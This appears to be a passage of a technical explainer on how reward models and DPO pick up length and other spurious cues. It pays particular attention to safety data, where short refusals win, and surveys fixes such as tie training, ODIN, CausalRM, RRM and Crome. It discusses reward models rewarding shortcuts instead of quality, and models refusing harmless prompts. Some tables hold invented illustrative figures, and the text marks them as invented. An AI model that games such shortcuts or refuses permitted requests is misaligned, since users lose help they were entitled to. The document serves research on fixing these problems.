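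| Accuracy before and after balancing | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did worse than always picking the longer answer, so it had learned little besides length. Balancing worked well on Stack Exchange. The resulting language model wrote shorter answers than it had before RLHF, and the simulated annotators preferred its answers to those from ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons.

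On RLCD, the correlation barely changed even though the longer answer now won only half the time. A preference for length can remain even when longer and shorter answers win equally often, as with the 1,000 votes. Singhal and colleagues offer another explanation, that a few easy pairs may largely determine what the model learns. Their reward models made confident predictions on only a small share of the training pairs, and those predictions mostly followed length.

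### Putting length into the loss

DPO has no separate reward model to correct. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead subtract α points of reward for every token and work through the derivation of DPO again. The new loss adds one term to the score difference in the ordinary DPO loss:

−log σ( DPO score difference + α (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

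With α at 0.01, a chosen answer 20 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.2 inside the brackets. This lowers the factor that scales the first update from 0.50 to 0.45. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.55. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen.

The term is also a form of regression adjustment with the length effect fixed in advance. In the weighted-sum model, the extra term already explains an effect of size α, so the model has to learn only the rest:

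length weight learned = length weight without the term − α

For the 1,000 votes, a term worth 0.90 would leave the model with no weight on length. With a smaller term, the model would still favor longer responses, and with a larger one, it would favor shorter ones.

Park and colleagues tested the loss on Pythia, a small open model, using HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries. The chosen answers in HH-RLHF were on average only four tokens longer than the rejected ones (79.6 against 75.7), yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The length term brought answers much closer to their original length. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, did not change significantly at the same β.

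They also compared models whose answers had the same average length, and the length term improved win rates by close to 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries. The ordinary models had a large β, which kept them near the reference copy, while the corrected ones had a small β and had moved further from it. The gain therefore comes from letting the model change more while preventing it from using that change to write longer answers.

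*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that part of the problem comes from DPO itself, because its updates are sensitive to the lengths of the two answers. The paper's method changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood, which shortened outputs by 10–40% and improved performance.

### A separate score for length

With a reward model, developers can let training estimate the length effect and then discard it. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score Q and a length score L. Their sum has to predict the labels, and an extra loss keeps them apart:

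|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

The first part pushes the quality score to be unrelated to length, and the second pushes the length score to track length. Another term keeps the two sets of output weights at right angles. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

The researchers trained it on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Language models trained on Q gave better answers at most lengths than models trained on an ordinary reward, and eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred those from the Q-trained models. Subtracting a length penalty during reinforcement learning also helped, but less.

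*ODIN* reports accuracy by stratum as well, which shows how far the correction went.

| Reward model | Chosen answer is longer (66% of test pairs) | Chosen answer is shorter (34%) | Equal weight to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 63% |
| *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% | 64% |

The ordinary model has higher crude accuracy, but *ODIN* is slightly ahead when both strata count equally. *ODIN*'s quality score is still wrong for more than half of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. These figures imply that it ranks the longer answer first in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

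That seems inconsistent with a correlation near zero. A likely reason is that the extra loss measures the correlation across a batch of answers to many prompts. Some prompts need long answers and others short ones, so the overall correlation can vanish while the model still favours the longer answer to each prompt. A loss based on length differences within pairs would address this directly.

### Factored reward models

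More recent work tries to avoid naming the nuisance feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Their method, CausalRM, computes the score from the causal part alone. Training minimises

label loss + reconstruction loss + limits on the information in each part − adversary's loss

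Each term has its own weight. The label loss trains the causal part to predict which answer won. The reconstruction loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation. The adversary is a small network trained to predict the winner from the non-causal part, and training changes that part until the adversary fails.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM on mathematics with *ODIN* and with a method based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which pushes the distribution of scores to be the same in every length group. Researchers must already know that length is the problem to use either *ODIN* or the MMD method. The last column gives the standard deviation of the average score across length groups, so a lower value means less sensitivity to length.

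| Reward model | Accuracy, familiar problems | Accuracy, new kinds of problem | Sensitivity to length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | – |
| *ODIN* | 68.8% | 83.2% | 0.12 |
| MMD | 69.3% | 83.6% | 0.09 |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 0.03 |

The sensitivity measure has the same weakness as *ODIN*'s correlation, because it pools answers to different problems. It also uses only chosen answers.

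More fundamentally, the method has only the labels to determine what counts as causal. In confounded pairs, length helps predict the label, and the adversary pushes information that predicts the label out of the non-causal part, so length can end up in the causal part and affect the score. Yang and colleagues prove that the method can recover the right factors under certain conditions, including enough variation in the data, but badly confounded pairs lack that variation.

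Their results with an artificial cue are better than this argument would suggest. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers in HH-RLHF, and tested reward models on pairs where the phrase was equally common on both sides. The ordinary model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy by another 3.3 points. Chosen and rejected answers in this experiment still differed in many genuine ways, so the model had other evidence to learn from. A dataset in which nearly every safe answer is a one-line refusal offers much less of that evidence.

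### When the better answer is the shorter one

The methods above also apply to safety data, but the correction may need to go in the opposite direction. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3 among answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning on those scores did not lengthen answers. They point out that a short reply, such as declining to answer, is often harmless. The baseline reward models in Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests also favoured shorter answers, so the reversal isn't unique to safety.

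A single length penalty for all prompts can then make the bias worse. The table applies the length-regularised DPO formula, with a length term of 0.90, to the two worked examples.

| Dataset | Length weight without the penalty | With the penalty | Preference for the shorter of two equally safe answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 1,000 overall votes | +0.90 | 0 | 29% → 50% |
| Safety labels, with safety misjudged in 15% of pairs | −1.39 | −2.29 | 80% → 91% |

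The penalty fixes the first model but damages the second, which now ranks a short, less safe answer above a longer, safer one because 2.29 exceeds its safety weight of 1.73.

The same thing can happen when the developer subtracts a length penalty directly from the reward. In the fireworks example, the one-line refusal had 8 words and an invented reward of 0.1, while the safe, detailed answer had a reward of 0.6. If that answer has 120 words, any penalty above about 0.0045 points per word (0.5/112) makes the refusal score higher. The penalty on verbosity would then bring back the curt refusals that rewarding safe completions was meant to replace.

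HH-RLHF mixes both kinds of data, so using one value of α for the whole dataset is risky. A developer can estimate the length effect separately for harmful and harmless prompts and let the correction have a different sign for each. *ODIN* needs a similar change, because its extra loss trains the length score to rise with length. If shorter answers usually win on harmful prompts, the loss should make the score fall with length on those prompts.

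### Separate labels for "safer" and "better"

One overall vote mixes safety with everything else annotators like. PKU-SafeRLHF avoids this by recording separate preferences for which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful, and by labeling each answer as safe or unsafe. If annotators had cast the 1,000 votes on helpfulness alone and marked the safer answer separately, the pairs would fall into four strata.

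| | Safer answer is also more helpful | Safer answer is less helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer answer is shorter | 480 | 320 |
| Safer answer is longer | 180 | 20 |

If the developer trains on the "safer" labels, a preference for brevity or helpfulness could explain the label in the 480 pairs at the top left. Of the two, only brevity could explain it in the 320 pairs, and only helpfulness in the 180. Neither could explain it in the remaining 20, so those pairs are the strongest evidence about safety itself. An overall vote would have hidden how few of them there are. The 320 pairs are the natural place to look for curt refusals that an editor could improve.

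Researchers can also use safety labels to reorder existing preferences. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make answers as helpful as possible while never giving an unsafe one. Under that constraint, a safe answer ranks above an unsafe one even if people found the unsafe one more helpful, and helpfulness decides between two safe answers. The method reorders the pairs by their safety labels and then applies a slightly modified DPO, without separate models of reward and harm. The paper reports that it performs about as well as more complex methods.

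Reordering changes the link with length, however. If every pair in the example has one safe and one unsafe answer, the method reverses 340 of the 1,000 votes and raises the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter from 50% to 80%. If the model misjudges safety in 15% of pairs, the data match the earlier worked example, with a length weight of −1.39. A model trained on the same texts can therefore learn to prefer long answers or short ones, depending on which labels the developer uses. In this case the link comes from the safe answers happening to be shorter in most pairs, so the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 would remove it.

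Separate scores can also help choose new pairs. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per prompt from the model they wanted to train. They used one model to score each answer for helpfulness and another to score it for harm. They chose the safe answer with the highest product of helpfulness and safety margin as the preferred one, which makes terse refusals less likely to be chosen. They usually used the most harmful answer as the rejected one.

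Compared with training on PKU-SafeRLHF's own pairs, this method cut the share of harmful answers from 66% to 58% for Alpaca and from 7.6% to 3.5% for Vicuna. Much of that drop may come from using the model's own answers, given the earlier results on where answers come from. In another test, picking a safe answer at random made the model about as safe as using the product rule did. The method also had to drop 34% of prompts for Alpaca because none of the model's 50 answers was safe enough, and no weighting scheme can restore those prompts.

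### Long and short refusals

Zhang and colleagues also report a small stratified analysis of refusals. They had trained Llama-3-8B on three kinds of answer to harmful requests: fixed refusals, a chat model's ordinary replies, and longer explanations written for each request. They wanted to know whether the explanations scored well on safety only because they were long.

Comparing all answers would mix short refusals with long, harmful instructions, so the researchers kept only the 998 answers that a grader classed as refusals. The harmfulness score runs from 1 (safest) to 5.

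| Training answers | Refusals, out of 520 prompts | Mean words | Mean harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed refusals | 315 | 17 | 1.09 |
| Ordinary replies | 331 | 26 | 1.05 |
| Explanations | 352 | 71 | 1.09 |

Refusals from the model trained on explanations were four times as long as those from the model trained on fixed refusals, and equally harmless on average. Across all 998 refusals, longer ones scored slightly worse (r = 0.21). But 96.3% had the safest possible score, so the correlation depends on the other 37 or so. Because the three models' average scores are so close, the correlation must come mostly from differences among refusals by the same model.

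Keeping only refusals also means selecting data after training. The three models refused different sets of prompts, and the prompts that only one model refused may be harder than the rest. The researchers' second check avoids this problem by pairing every prompt with both a terse refusal and a padded one that added words without content. The judge gave both the safest score. This rules out a penalty for padding, but the test could not have detected a bonus because the terse refusal already had the safest possible score.

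A refusal can be much longer without becoming noticeably more harmful, so penalising length within refusals in training data would gain little safety and would discourage explanations. The evidence covers only fairly short texts, because the models could write at most 100 tokens per answer.

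## Adding tied pairs and pairs that run against the correlation

Weighting and balancing can only use combinations of features that a dataset already contains. When almost every safe answer is short, the few long ones get too much weight, so it is better to add pairs that supply the missing information. One option is a tied pair, which has two equally good outputs that differ in a nuisance feature such as length. The other is a counter-correlated pair, in which the better output has the nuisance value that usually goes with the worse one, such as a safe answer that is longer than the unsafe one.

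### Tie training step by step

The method that Moya and colleagues call tie training has three steps.

1. Find or make two answers to the same prompt that are equally good but differ in nuisance features.
2. Mark one of them as chosen by flipping a coin, or include the pair twice, once with each label.
3. Mix the ties with the ordinary pairs and train with the usual DPO or reward-model loss.

Always marking the same kind of answer in a tied pair as chosen, such as the longer one, would create a new bias. When there are few ties, including each pair twice, with each answer marked as chosen once, is safer than picking the chosen answer at random, because 30 coin flips can easily come out 19 to 11.

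For the fireworks prompt, a developer could pair the safe 120-word answer with a 70-word version that gives the same advice, and label the two a tie. The one-line refusal would not work as the shorter answer because it is less useful, though equally safe, and labeling that pair a tie would teach the model that usefulness doesn't matter.

How a developer makes tied pairs depends on what the audit found. If it identified a specific feature, an editor can change that feature. If it produced only a list of suspected features, an editor can vary each one while keeping the content the same. If it found no suspected features, a developer can borrow answers from other prompts, as the RRM method described below does. Moya and colleagues consider how to build ties systematically at scale an open problem.

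### Why ties shrink the nuisance weight

In the simplified case where a model scores answers by a weighted sum of features, let m be the score difference between two tied answers, multiplied by β. Training on both labels gives an average loss of

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

This is lowest when m is zero, so the two answers should get the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), a follow-up by Moya, Thornley and others, works out what one step of training does to the weights:

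change in weights = −learning rate × (β/2) × tanh(m/2) × Δ

Δ is again the difference in features between the two answers. Because the answers are equally safe, the safety entry in Δ is zero, and the tie directly affects only the weights of the features that differ.

In the worked example where the model misjudges safety in 15% of pairs, brevity had a weight of 1.39, so the model gives the shorter of two tied answers a 0.80 probability of being preferred. A label that favours the shorter answer raises the brevity weight with a pull of 0.20, and one that favours the longer answer lowers it with a pull of 0.80. If the two labels are equally common, the weight falls on average until it reaches zero. Both pulls are then 0.50 and cancel, so balanced ties cannot push the weight past zero.

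Suppose the developer adds one tie for every three ordinary pairs, and the two answers in each tie differ only in length. The brevity weight drops from 1.39 to 0.78, and the probability that the model picks the shorter of two equally safe answers drops from 0.80 to 0.69. Being shorter now offsets about half of a full safety difference, down from 80%.

The safety weight also falls, from 1.73 to 1.59, because the model refits it to the ordinary pairs as the brevity weight falls. With a much larger share of ties, the brevity weight approaches zero and the safety weight returns to 1.73, the value the model would learn from safety alone.

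Moya and colleagues derive a general bound using the straight-line approximation and some further conditions. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs, λ the mean squared nuisance difference in those pairs, and s the same quantity in the ties. Tie training then shrinks the nuisance weight to at most this fraction of its former size:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

In the worked example, the bound is 0.75 and the exact fraction is 0.56. The exact fraction is lower because the model already ranks most ordinary pairs confidently, so those pairs do little to counteract the ties. If s were five times λ, the bound would be 0.375, so ties with a large contrast in the nuisance feature are more effective.

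The two answers can differ slightly in quality. In one simulation, the intended features of the tied answers had a fiftieth of the variance of the nuisance features, and the nuisance weights still shrank about as predicted. Larger differences do more harm, because balanced labels then train the model to ignore a real difference in quality. Even if two separately written answers are equally safe, the model may wrongly score one as safer, and the ties would then shrink its safety weight too. Creating the pair by editing a single answer makes this less likely.

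### Hotels with and without ties

Moya and colleagues tested tied pairs on their hotel comparisons, where irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with quality. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they kept all 5,000 ordinary pairs and added enough tied pairs to make up 30% of the data.

The two hotels in a tie were nearly equal in true quality. In an informative tie, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive, in random order. In an uninformative tie, the details were still correlated with quality, so the two hotels had similar details. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the model picked the better hotel.

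| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The extra contrast caused the ten-point gap between informative and uninformative ties. The models with ties were trained on more data in total, but that can't explain this gap, because the informative and uninformative groups had the same number of pairs.

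In the bottom row, the model oddly did worst on the test where the correlation was absent. A model unaffected by the irrelevant details would do equally well on all three tests, and one that still put positive weight on them would do worst when the correlation was reversed. No single weight on the details would produce the observed pattern, so a weighted sum doesn't fully describe what the language model is doing.

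In a further experiment with five runs per setting, accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when ties made up half the data. About half of that gain came from the first 10% of ties. Results also varied less between runs as the share of ties grew.

The team also added ties to the training data of the small neural network, whose accuracy on the reversed test had stayed near 25% however many ordinary pairs it was trained on. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on that test rose to about 70%, and the network did no worse on pairs like the training data. Ties made little difference in small training sets, where the network still had too little data of any kind. The test favoured the method because each tie flipped exactly the features that the reversed test would flip.

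### Choosing which ties to train on

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both answers equally. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then uses it to rank the candidate ties in one of two ways.

The more thorough method estimates each tie's influence, which is how much adding the tie would reduce the model's reliance on nuisance features. Influence depends on the size of the score difference, m, and on whether the tie's effect, after the other weights have readjusted, counteracts the model's current reliance on those features. Some ties would increase that reliance. In a linear model, the formula predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 99.8% of ties, including every tie it predicted would do harm.

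Computing influence in a language model takes a lot of compute because it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature. A method that takes less compute picks the ties with the largest absolute score differences, which can be calculated from just the probabilities that the trained model and its reference copy give to each answer. If the nuisance differences follow a suitable bell-shaped distribution, no other ranking based only on score differences does better on average. In the linear experiment, 100 ties chosen this way improved accuracy under reversal as much as about 300 random ones.

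If a developer's pool of ties came from human judgments, some pairs would be labeled ties by mistake when one answer is better. A good model would give those pairs large score differences, so ranking by score difference would select them first. These experiments could not reveal this weakness because each tie came from an edit known to preserve quality.

### Blue diamonds in safety data

*Selective Tie Learning* also tested the method on real safety data with an artificial nuisance feature. The researchers took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which the same model had written one safe answer and one unsafe answer. They inserted between zero and eight small blue diamond emojis into each answer, never the same number in both. The safe answer had more diamonds in about 97.5% of the 5,000 training pairs.

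To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with a copy of it with every diamond removed, and chose the label by coin flip. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from the start on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties, and checked how often it scored the safe answer higher in 1,023 new pairs.

The table's last column measures sensitivity to diamonds as the mean squared score difference between safe answers that differ only in their diamonds. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two tests, because the first and third tests mirror each other and average to the second.

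| Training data | Safe answer usually has more diamonds | Diamonds unrelated to safety | Safe answer usually has fewer | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 96.1% | 71.1% | about 46% | 20.69 |
| With 500 random ties | about 96% | 77.5% | 59.3% | 5.15 |
| With 500 ties chosen by score difference | about 94% | 81.3% | 68.4% | 2.05 |
| With all 2,000 ties | 92.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% | 0.70 |

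The ordinary model had learned to favor answers with more diamonds. Its results imply that it ranked the safe answer first in 97% of pairs where that answer had more diamonds, but in only 45% where it had fewer. After training on all 2,000 ties, the figures were 93% and 75%, so the ties removed most of the model's reliance on diamonds but not all of it. The first figure fell slightly because the model relied less on a clue that happened to favor the safe answer in those pairs.

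Choosing ties by score difference beat choosing them at random at every partial budget. Here it also beat choosing them by influence, which reached 79.5% in the middle test with 500 ties. The pattern was similar in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. When safe answers usually had fewer diamonds, its accuracy was 71.1% with 500 selected ties, 63.4% with 500 random ties, and about 80% with the full pool.

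With 100 selected ties, further training of the model that had already learned from the ordinary pairs gave 61.3% accuracy when safe answers had fewer diamonds, compared with 50.3% for fresh training. With all 2,000 ties, fresh training did better, at 75.5% compared with 66.8%. In continued training, the model's sensitivity to diamonds rose from 20.69 to 24.65 even though its accuracy improved. A developer with many ties should therefore retrain from the beginning, and should measure sensitivity directly instead of inferring it from accuracy.

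This is the closest test so far to the problem of confounded safety pairs, but diamonds are an easy case because removing them doesn't affect how safe or useful an answer is. Shortening an answer or deleting its apology can affect both. The study also measured only how the model ranks existing answers, not whether its own answers became safer or whether it refused fewer harmless requests.

### Pairs that run against the correlation

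For the fireworks prompt, a counter-correlated pair could combine the safe 120-word answer with a single unsafe sentence that states the current needed to ignite the material. The safe answer is labeled as preferred even though it is much longer, so a model that favors short answers would choose the wrong one.

Counter-correlated pairs lower the nuisance weight faster than tied pairs do. The table shows the effect of adding each kind to the worked example. In the counter-correlated pairs, the safer answer is always the longer one, and the model misjudges safety in 15% of them, as before.

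| Added pairs, as a share of all data | Brevity weight with ties | Brevity weight with counter-correlated pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.42 | −0.41 |

The bottom row shows that too many counter-correlated pairs produce a model that prefers long answers, because they keep lowering the brevity weight after it reaches zero. In this example, the right share is 37.5%, where the safer answer is shorter in exactly half of all pairs. A developer using counter-correlated pairs has to measure the original imbalance and calculate the right share separately for each nuisance feature, which isn't necessary with ties.

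An editor can make a pair that runs against the correlation by removing the usual advantage from the better answer or by giving it to the worse one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) takes the second approach, rewriting rejected answers to add flaws that reward models tend to score highly, such as jargon or vagueness.

Careless edits can make the labels wrong. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses edited copies of chosen answers to detect shortcuts, has useful safeguards against this. It shortens a chosen answer only if that answer is substantially longer than the rejected one, which makes length a plausible shortcut. It discards edits that share too little text with the original, and for structured material such as equations it requires the edit to keep every number. If no edit passes, the pair keeps its ordinary weight. A safety version would need a different rule about numbers, since the numbers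 are the dangerous part of the fireworks answer.

Another risk is that correcting one shortcut will make the model rely more on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this can happen because reward models typically rely on several nuisance features that are correlated with one another. For example, adding pairs in which long safe answers win might remove a preference for short answers but leave a preference for apologies unchanged or even strengthen it. Ties can reduce this risk if the two answers differ in many features at once, because balanced labels then discourage the model from relying on whichever of those features it is using.

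### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed a way to make tied pairs without knowing what the nuisance features are. *RRM* (robust reward model) starts from the idea that a good answer has to suit its prompt, whereas length, bold type and stock phrases look the same under any prompt.

For each prompt, the method takes the two original answers and borrows four more from two other prompts. It then labels the new comparisons by rule:

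- An answer written for this prompt beats a borrowed one.
- Two borrowed answers are tied.

Each original pair therefore yields eight new comparisons with a winner and six ties. Half of the borrowed answers were chosen under their own prompts and half were rejected, so across the whole dataset the winners and losers in the eight comparisons are equally long, equally bold and equally likely to open with a stock phrase. The old correlation remains only in the original comparisons.

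Liu and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B this way, which raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. They also used the old and new reward models to label data for DPO. The language model trained with the new labels scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, compared with 7.27 for the one trained with the old labels. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was also higher, at 52.49% compared with 33.46%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the approach works well.

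The rules assume that even a rejected answer is an acceptable reply to its own prompt. This assumption is reasonable for general chat but not for safety data, where the rejected answer may be dangerous instructions. A refusal taken from another harmful prompt may be a good reply to this one, but the rules would rank the dangerous instructions above it.

The ties have a similar problem. Labeling a dangerous borrowed answer equal to a harmless one lowers the safety weight along with the others. *Selective Tie Learning* says its theory does not cover these pairs, because two answers to different prompts usually differ in more than nuisance features. A developer could exclude comparisons that an unsafe answer would win, and tie only borrowed answers with the same safety label, but no published work has tested either change.

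### Changing one quality at a time

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses tied pairs to teach the reward model which qualities to ignore. It also adds pairs that teach the model which qualities should matter. To make these, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them without changing the others. The better version becomes the chosen answer.

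Crome makes ties by placing pairs of answers, including the rewritten pairs, under an unrelated question, where neither answer is useful. If making an answer clearer also made it longer, the two answers still differ in length under the unrelated question, and the tie teaches the model to ignore that difference. Crome then discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence.

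Crome relies on the language model to name the qualities that matter and to change them one at a time, but it does not need a list of nuisance features. Its mathematical guarantee also assumes that changing a quality never changes a nuisance feature. Safety edits often break that assumption, because removing dangerous steps also shortens the answer.

The researchers trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench. A pairwise model takes both answers as input and picks one, while a scoring model scores each answer separately.

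| Base model | Type | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Scoring | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 74.0% | 75.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Scoring | 68.0% | 72.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 42.0% | 47.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Scoring | 50.2% | 50.1% | 60.0% |

Crome beat RRM on safety in all six comparisons, by 6.5 to 12.4 points. RRM's effect on safety was mixed, and in the first row it did worse than ordinary training, which would fit the concern about its labelling rules. Crome scored slightly lower than RRM on ordinary chat questions in five of the six comparisons.

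Crome got its better safety scores without rewarding refusals indiscriminately. The researchers had Gemma-2-9B write several answers to each prompt in WildGuardTest, a safety test with harmful and harmless prompts, and used each reward model to pick the best answer. The answers picked using Crome had a lower attack success rate than those picked using the other two reward models, with about the same refusal rate on harmless prompts.

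Some of the gain may come from knowledge encoded in Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that generated the new answers. When the team replaced it with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, safety accuracy in the first setting was 83.5%, still well above ordinary training and RRM.

In the experiments, every version with ties did better on average than one with only the rewritten pairs. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. On a version of that test with superficial changes to the text, the best ties were made by rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its original style. Plain paraphrases are simpler, but they can accidentally change the content, and their small changes in style may not resemble the differences that occur in practice.

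### Can anyone certify a tie?

Critics of tie training object that it assumes people can judge quality accurately, which is the ability they lack. If people could tell which answers were equal in quality, they could label ordinary pairs correctly too. If they are fooled by answers that merely look good, they will call two answers equal when one is worse but looks as good.

Suppose, in the weighted-sum model, that a judge who likes long answers mistakenly labels a long answer as tied with a short one that is 0.2 units safer. Balanced labels push the score difference between them to zero, which happens when the length weight is 0.2 times the safety weight, so the ties pull the length weight toward the judge's bias instead of toward zero.

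Moya and colleagues accept that true quality is hidden and must be estimated from noisy feedback or an imperfect reward model. They reply that ties need only be approximate, meaning that differences in true quality must be small compared with differences in nuisance features. How much error the method can tolerate is still an open question.

The method can bring a model closer to the best available judgment, but not beyond it. A developer might label most pairs with quick ratings and ask experts to check a small set of ties more slowly. The quick raters may see a large difference between two answers that the experts consider equal, and training on these ties makes the model rely less on whatever impressed the quick raters. Nobody has yet tested this on real preference data.

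Asking the experts to pick a winner in each close pair would be riskier than choosing by coin flip, which cannot consistently favor one kind of answer. The smaller the real difference, the more easily length or tone can sway the experts, and even a slight preference for longer answers would put a consistent pattern into the labels.

The number of ties that need expert attention may also be manageable, since the first 10% in the hotel experiment was only about 560 pairs.

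## Testing what the trained model has learned

The trained model still needs testing whichever repair a developer chooses, because a model that learned brevity can do well on new pairs that resemble its training data. A useful test presents cases where a model that learned safety would behave differently from one that learned brevity.

### A test plan

1. Score held-out pairs in three versions: with the safer answer usually shorter, as in training, with length unrelated to safety, and with the safer answer usually longer.
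2. Compare equally safe answers that differ in detail. Include pairs that are equally useful, and pairs that set a safe, detailed answer against a curt refusal.
3. Give the model harmful and harmless prompts with matching wording, and record separately how often it answers the harmful ones and refuses the harmless ones.
4. Rate how useful the model's answers are, counting only the safe ones.

The table shows invented results for three models. The weights, 1.73 for safety and 1.39 for brevity, come from the earlier worked example, in which the model misjudges safety in 15% of pairs. The first five rows follow from those weights, and the last three are made up to show a plausible pattern.

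| Test | Learned safety | Learned brevity | Learned both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks the safer answer first, correlation kept | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Same, correlation removed | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Same, correlation reversed | 85% | 20% | 85% |
| Average loss, correlation kept → reversed | 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 1.33 | 0.32 → 0.78 |
| Probability of preferring the shorter of two equally good answers | 50% | 80% | 80% |
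| Harmful prompts answered harmfully | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Harmless prompts with matching wording refused | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| Usefulness of safe answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A model passes the held-out test if its accuracy stays level as the correlation weakens and reverses. The model that learned both also passes, but it can be identified by its loss and its preference between equally good answers. A developer who measured only harmful answers could not tell the three models apart.

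### Pairs in three versions

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, already uses this design for length and formatting. It includes every answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. It compares each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one. The better answer has the richer style in "easy" comparisons, the same style as the worse answer in "normal" ones, and the plainer style in "hard" ones.

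Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B that scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons, 70.6% on the normal ones and 42.4% on the hard ones. After they reweighted the training pairs and trained again, the hard score rose to 56.6% and the easy score fell to 73.6%, which shrank the gap between them from 45 points to 17. The overall average only went from 66.9% to 66.4%, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed the change.

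The reweighting also made the new reward model much worse on harmless prompts that look harmful, where it should prefer the helpful answer to a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs. A repair aimed at style can therefore damage safety behaviour, which is a good reason to run the whole test plan after every repair.

*RM-Bench* has 157 harmless prompts of this kind and 284 harmful ones for which the better answer is always a refusal. Scores on the two groups should stay separate, because a model that favours refusals regardless of the prompt would do well on the harmful prompts and badly on the harmless ones. GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so a model could also pick the right answer on the harmful prompts by recognising which model wrote it. Neither group compares a refusal with a safe, detailed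 answer to a harmful prompt, so a developer would have to write those pairs.

### Holding quality fixed

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests for length bias using school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem has an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a longer version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer is used.

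An older reward model did better when the correct answer was long, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, did worse. After correcting a bias, a developer should therefore test for bias in both directions. Fein and colleagues also found that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, so developers should test the effect of hedges separately.

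Scoring usefulness only among safe answers stops dangerous detail from counting as quality. But two models' averages may then cover different prompts, as with OpenAI's helpfulness scores. A similar problem arises in *JudgeSense* (2026), where one language model acting as a judge declined a quarter of the items in a task and another declined none. The paper therefore reports worst-case bounds alongside the averages.

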